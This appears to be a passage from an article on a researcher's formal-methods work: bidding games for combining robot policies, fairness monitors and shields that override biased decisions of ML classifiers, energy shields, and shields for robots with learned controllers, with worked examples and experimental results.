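Avni, Mallik and Sadhukhan (2023) used such games in *Auction-Based Scheduling* to combine two policies with different goals. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the two may choose opposite directions for the same robot. Each policy has a budget and bids to choose the next action. The designer computes each policy separately, as if the other were an opponent. If the two threshold budgets add up to less than 1, the total budget can be split so that each policy gets more than its threshold, and the robot achieves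 both goals.

In one of the paper's examples, the robot starts at a, from which it can go to b or e. From b it can continue to c or d, and from e to f or g. The blue policy must reach c, d or g, and the red policy must reach d or f. If the robot goes to b, blue is certain to succeed, and if it goes to e, blue can still reach g by winning the auction there, so blue's threshold is 1/4. Red must win the auction at b or e, whichever the robot reaches, so its threshold is 1/2.

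Blue starts with 0.4 and red with 0.6. At a, red is indifferent and bids nothing. Blue bids 0.25, wins and moves the robot to b, which leaves blue with 0.15 and red with 0.85. Red then bids 0.5 and moves the robot to d, which satisfies both goals. A fixed order of turns could fail here. If red always moved at a and blue at b and e, blue could choose c or g, and red would never reach its target.

The contracts in Mallik's thesis required two components to negotiate over their behaviour. Here the policies need to coordinate only the split of the budget. If one goal changes, the designer can replace the policy for that goal and keep the other, as long as the thresholds still fit within the budget.

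Two policies are often incompatible when each is designed to treat the other as an adversary, because that assumption is too pessimistic. Avni and colleagues therefore studied a weaker requirement, under which each policy only has to work if the other acts sensibly towards its own goal. Two compatible policies then always exist if no position has more than two exits and some path satisfies both goals.

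In ordinary bidding games, a player also cannot stay safe forever while an unsafe position remains reachable. *Bidding Games with Charging* (Avni, Goharshady and colleagues, 2024) lets players top up their budgets at certain positions, which makes lasting safety possible in some of these games. Threshold budgets still exist, but they are harder to compute. According to Mallik, the paper received a best-paper nomination at CONCUR 2024, a conference on concurrency theory.

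*Bidding Games on Markov Decision Processes with Quantitative Reachability Objectives* (2024) adds random moves to bidding games, and *Multi-Player Discrete-Bidding Games; Determinacy, Equilibria, and Complexity* (2026) extends auction-based scheduling to more than two policies. Mallik still works on bidding games with Henzinger's group. In *Generalized Bidding Games*, Asadi, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) let some positions belong permanently to one player, which can lower a threshold that is too high. They proved that if every auction has two possible outcomes and each auction is replaced with a fair coin toss, the probability of winning is 1 minus the threshold. In the robot example, blue would reach its target with probability 3/4 and red with probability 1/2.

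### Formal methods and learned software

In June 2023, Mallik told Könighofer that machine-learned components were replacing hand-written code in cyber-physical and other automated systems, which he called a major paradigm shift. He said machine learning had achieved what was "previously unthinkable" but had also made formal analysis harder.

He still considered proofs useful. Researchers could verify feedback loops that contain a neural-network controller, and they could guarantee safety by placing a shield around a learned component. For black-box learned systems, they could compute controllers with "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantees, which means that a result lies within a stated error with a stated probability. The fairness monitors give statistical guarantees of this kind.

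Mallik considered monitoring a complement to methods that reduce bias before deployment. He said those methods need knowledge of the system, and that conditions may change after the designers have finished. He described bias monitoring as a new branch of formal methods that he was seeing "being born first-hand".

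## IMDEA Software since 2024: shields and a research group

Mallik had moved to Madrid by 31 December 2024, when IMDEA Software published an interview that introduced him as its newest assistant professor. In it he described the ISTA monitors as "independent third-party fairness watchdogs". A regulator can use such a monitor to detect bias in a bank's decisions, but only after applicants have received them. Much of his work in Madrid concerns shields, which receive each decision before it takes effect and can replace it. The operator has to let a shield make the final decision, which gives it more authority than a monitor.

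*Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems* (Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues, December 2024) presents a monitor that warns of danger early enough for a shield or a backup controller to intervene. Without a model of the vehicle or its controller, the monitor estimates velocity, acceleration and higher-order rates of change from the vehicle's last few observed states, then extrapolates. Time to collision, a common measure in autonomous driving, assumes that the vehicle keeps its current velocity, which works badly in bends. The new monitor predicted violations better in tests with a one-tenth-scale racing car and a simplified F-16 fighter jet. Its error grows the further ahead it predicts, and the proven bound on that error holds only for smooth motion.

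### Fairness shields

Mallik began the work on fairness shields at ISTA and finished it at IMDEA, working with Henzinger, Kueffner, and two researchers from Graz University of Technology, Filip Cano and Bettina Könighofer. The paper appeared in 2025 at AAAI, a large AI conference. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem that software can be fair on average and still produce a biased set of decisions in a particular year. Regulators usually look at the actual decisions over a fixed period, so the shield has to keep the bias in those decisions within a limit.

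For each applicant, the shield receives the person's group, the software's recommendation and the cost of reversing it. The cost can be the same for everyone, or lower for borderline cases. The shield needs no other information about the applicant. Its design combines a hard constraint with a cost to minimise:

- After T decisions, the bias φ must be at most κ in every sequence that can occur.
- Among all shields that ensure this, the designer wants the one with the lowest expected total cost of reversals.

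For demographic parity, φ is the absolute gap between the acceptance rates observed so far in the two groups.

The algorithm works backwards from the last decision. Write v(h) for the lowest expected cost still to come after a history h. Once all T decisions are in, v(h) is 0 if φ(h) ≤ κ and infinite otherwise. Before that,

v(h) = Σₓ θ(x) · min{ v(h, keep), c + v(h, reverse) },

where θ(x) is the probability that x is the next input and c is the cost of reversing its recommendation. The infinite values exclude every choice that could make a violation unavoidable later.

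Suppose there are four decisions in total and κ is 0.7. After three of them, the bank has accepted the only applicant from group a and neither of the two from group b. The last decision can go as follows:

| Last applicant and recommendation | Gap if kept | Gap if reversed | Shield's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group a, accept | 1 | 0.5 | Reverse |
| Group a, reject | 0.5 | 1 | Keep |
| Group b, accept | 0.67 | 1 | Keep |
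| Group b, reject | 1 | 0.67 | Reverse |

If the four inputs are equally likely and each reversal costs 1, the expected cost at this point is 0.5.

The decision before that shows why the shield needs to look ahead. At that point, group a has had one applicant, who was accepted, and group b has had one, who was rejected. The software recommends rejecting a second applicant from b. Keeping the rejection leads to the situation in the table, with an expected cost of 0.5. Reversing it costs 1 immediately, but then no last decision could break the limit. The shield therefore keeps the rejection. If this particular reversal cost only 0.2, the shield would accept the applicant.

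The gap depends only on the four counters that the ISTA monitors also use, so the algorithm can treat all histories with the same counts as one. With four possible inputs and two possible outputs at each step, 100 decisions have 8¹⁰⁰ histories, too many to go through. For up to 100 decisions there are only about 4.6 million combinations of counts, and computing a shield took about a second.

The designer has to know or estimate θ. A poor estimate makes the shield intervene more than necessary but does not weaken the fairness guarantee, which holds for every sequence.

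Cano and colleagues tested the shields on the standard datasets Adult (incomes), COMPAS (criminal risk assessments), German Credit and Bank Marketing. They trained classifiers with four methods meant to produce fair decisions and one ordinary method. Without a shield, the classifiers broke the limit in 44% of cases for demographic parity and 65% for equal opportunity. A fixed-horizon shield, which guarantees fairness after a set number of decisions, prevented all violations.

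The shields made the classifiers less accurate. At a limit of 0.1, shields for demographic parity lowered accuracy by less than 9 percentage points in every setting, and often by less than 2. Shields for equal opportunity lowered it far more. In two of the seven combinations of dataset and protected attribute, the loss was between 52 and 61 points, which would make most classifiers useless. This may be partly because the shield receives information about whether an applicant was qualified only after the decision, but has to keep within the limit whether or not they were. The loss was generally smaller for classifiers trained to be fair, because they needed fewer corrections.

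A hard constraint can also force the shield to disregard applicants' merits. Suppose the limit is just under 0.01 for 100 decisions and the first 99 applicants all come from group a. If the hundredth comes from group b, that group's acceptance rate will be either 0 or 1, so the shield must have accepted all 99 earlier applicants or rejected them all. Cano and colleagues expect such lopsided sequences to be rare.

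### Fairness period after period

A bank that has to pass a check every quarter could restart the same shield each time. Its decisions would be fair within each quarter, but might be unfair when the quarters are combined. Suppose 1 person from group a and 99 from group b apply in the first quarter, and the bank rejects them all. In the next quarter, 99 people from a and 1 from b apply, and the bank accepts them all. The gap in acceptance rates is zero in both quarters, but over the half-year the bank has accepted 99% of group a and 1% of group b.

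Restarting is guaranteed to work only if equally many people from each group appear in every period. (For equal opportunity, this means equally many qualified people.) Cano and colleagues also tried a shield that keeps each group's acceptance rate between fixed bounds, which need enough applicants from both groups, and one that they recomputed at the start of each period to take past decisions into account. In simulations with ten periods of 50 decisions, the shields met the fairness requirement in these shares of cases:

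| Periodic shield | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Same shield restarted | 95.7% | 100% |
| Fixed bounds on each group's rate | 83.1% | 56.4% |
| Recomputed each period | 100% | 100% |

Recomputing worked best, but its guarantee also depends on a condition, roughly that neither group is too small. For equal opportunity, this condition held in only about half the cases, so the 100% is partly an experimental result without a proof.

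Three of Mallik's co-authors, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, have since criticised the design in *Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026). They object that the earlier shields switch abruptly between no intervention and full control and guarantee nothing about the long run. An energy shield instead reverses decisions with a probability that rises as the running figure moves away from a chosen point.

They explain it with a website that shows each visitor an advertisement from company A or company B. Suppose the site picks A 65% of the time, but each company has paid for half the views. The designer can set the shield to replace an advertisement from A with probability 0.23 when A's share is one half. A's chance of appearing is then 0.65 × 0.77, or about 0.5, so the share tends to stay there. When the share is higher, the shield intervenes more often. The share converges to one half with probability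 one, and in the long run the shield changes 15% of all choices, the difference between 65% and 50%.

The tradeoff is that the short-term limit holds only with high probability and only after a burn-in period. An auditor could still find a violation at the end of a year, which a fixed-horizon shield rules out. If the site's own preference for A changes over time in an unknown way, the shield can guarantee only that the share ends up within some interval, not that it converges to one half.

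The 2026 paper also compares energy shields with the earlier ones on three datasets. After 500 decisions, the average gap was 0.026 with energy shields and 0.072 with shields recomputed each period. The energy shields intervened about 25 times per run and the recomputed ones about 6 times. The results differ partly because only the energy shields had a long-run target of 0.075, while the others just had to stay below 0.15. For a legal limit with a fixed reporting date, the 2025 design still gives the stronger guarantee.

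### Safety requirements that change during operation

Mallik also developed shields for robots, working with three new co-authors: Davide Corsi of the University of California, Irvine, and Andoni Rodríguez and César Sánchez, both of IMDEA. They consider a robot with an unverified machine-learned controller. The shield has a list of permitted actions for each state of the robot, computed by abstraction-based control. If the controller proposes an action on the list, the shield allows it. Otherwise it substitutes the closest permitted action. The designer needs a model of how the robot moves, but does not have to analyse the neural network.

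Earlier shields of this kind had a fixed safety requirement, whereas a robot in an unknown building discovers obstacles as it goes. The designer could prepare a shield for every combination of requirements, but ten requirements already have 1,024 combinations. Computing a new shield whenever the requirements change avoids this, but the delay could be dangerous. Corsi and colleagues instead prepare one shield for each individual requirement, ten in this case, and combine them during operation:

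1. In each state, keep only the actions that all the relevant shields permit.
2. Remove dead ends. If one shield permits only a left turn in some state and another permits only a right turn, no action is left there. The algorithm removes such states with the loop that solves ordinary safety games.

The loop runs faster here than it would from scratch because the individual shields have already excluded many moves. The first step removes no useful action, since a controller that meets all the requirements must also meet each one.

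In the experiments, the robot could see only a square area around itself. On the coarsest grid, this area had 400 cells, any of which might contain an obstacle. The method needed 400 shields, while having a separate shield for every possible arrangement of obstacles would have required 2⁴⁰⁰.

The shield treats everything beyond the visible square as an obstacle, so the robot must always be able to stay within the area it can currently see. After each move the robot sees a new square, and the program computes a new shield. A newly visible obstacle may leave too little room for a manoeuvre the robot needs, in which case no action is safe under the new shield. The program therefore switches to a new shield only if it covers the robot's current state, and otherwise keeps the old one. The old shield remains safe because it can keep the robot inside the earlier square indefinitely, provided that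 the obstacles there don't move.

Preparation took about 3 minutes on the coarsest grid and 19 minutes on the finest, on a personal computer. Corsi and colleagues then ran 70 random navigation tasks on each grid. Adapting the shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average, up to five times faster than computing a new one from scratch. That is still slow for this robot, whose model uses time steps of 0.1 seconds. In principle, the robot could keep using the old shield while the new one is being adapted, since the old one stays valid.

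The robot never hit an obstacle, but it sometimes got stuck, a known problem with shields. The guarantee also doesn't cover moving obstacles, such as pedestrians. Corsi and colleagues plan to work on both problems.

### Inconsistent decisions

Mallik has also kept developing methods that detect problems without intervening, in two projects with Ashutosh Gupta of the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, introduced Clemont, a monitor that raises an alarm when two similar inputs have led to different outputs, as when a bank treats two nearly identical applicants differently. Because four counters are not enough for this, Clemont stores all past decisions and searches them for close neighbours of each new input. It took at most a few seconds per decision on an image classifier with over 350 million parameters,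 and it found violations in most tests, even for models trained to be robust. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, looked for a more specific fault before deployment. A glitch occurs when a small, steady change in one input makes the output jump one way and then back, as when a university rejects applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65. In a model for breast cancer, the predicted likelihood of malignancy briefly fell and rose again as a measure of cell deformity increased. Three oncologists confirmed that this was an anomaly. Finding glitches in models that combine many decision trees is NP-complete even for trees of depth 4, so nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case. The group's tool, Vikriti, still handled most of the tested models, with up to 1,000 trees, within about an hour and a half.

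### Model error and the Ramón y Cajal fellowship

The robot shields can adapt to new obstacles, but they need a correct model of the robot and a fixed bound on disturbances. In the 2024 interview, Mallik said his future group would work on this dependence. He said real systems almost always differ from their models, and existing remedies are "often too rigid" because the designer must fix a bound on the error in advance. He wants control software that tolerates errors discovered only during operation, without the worst-case bound that his 2019 method needed.

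The Ramón y Cajal fellowship will support this research. In its announcement, IMDEA Software described the goal as design methods that account for uncertainty about the model from the start.
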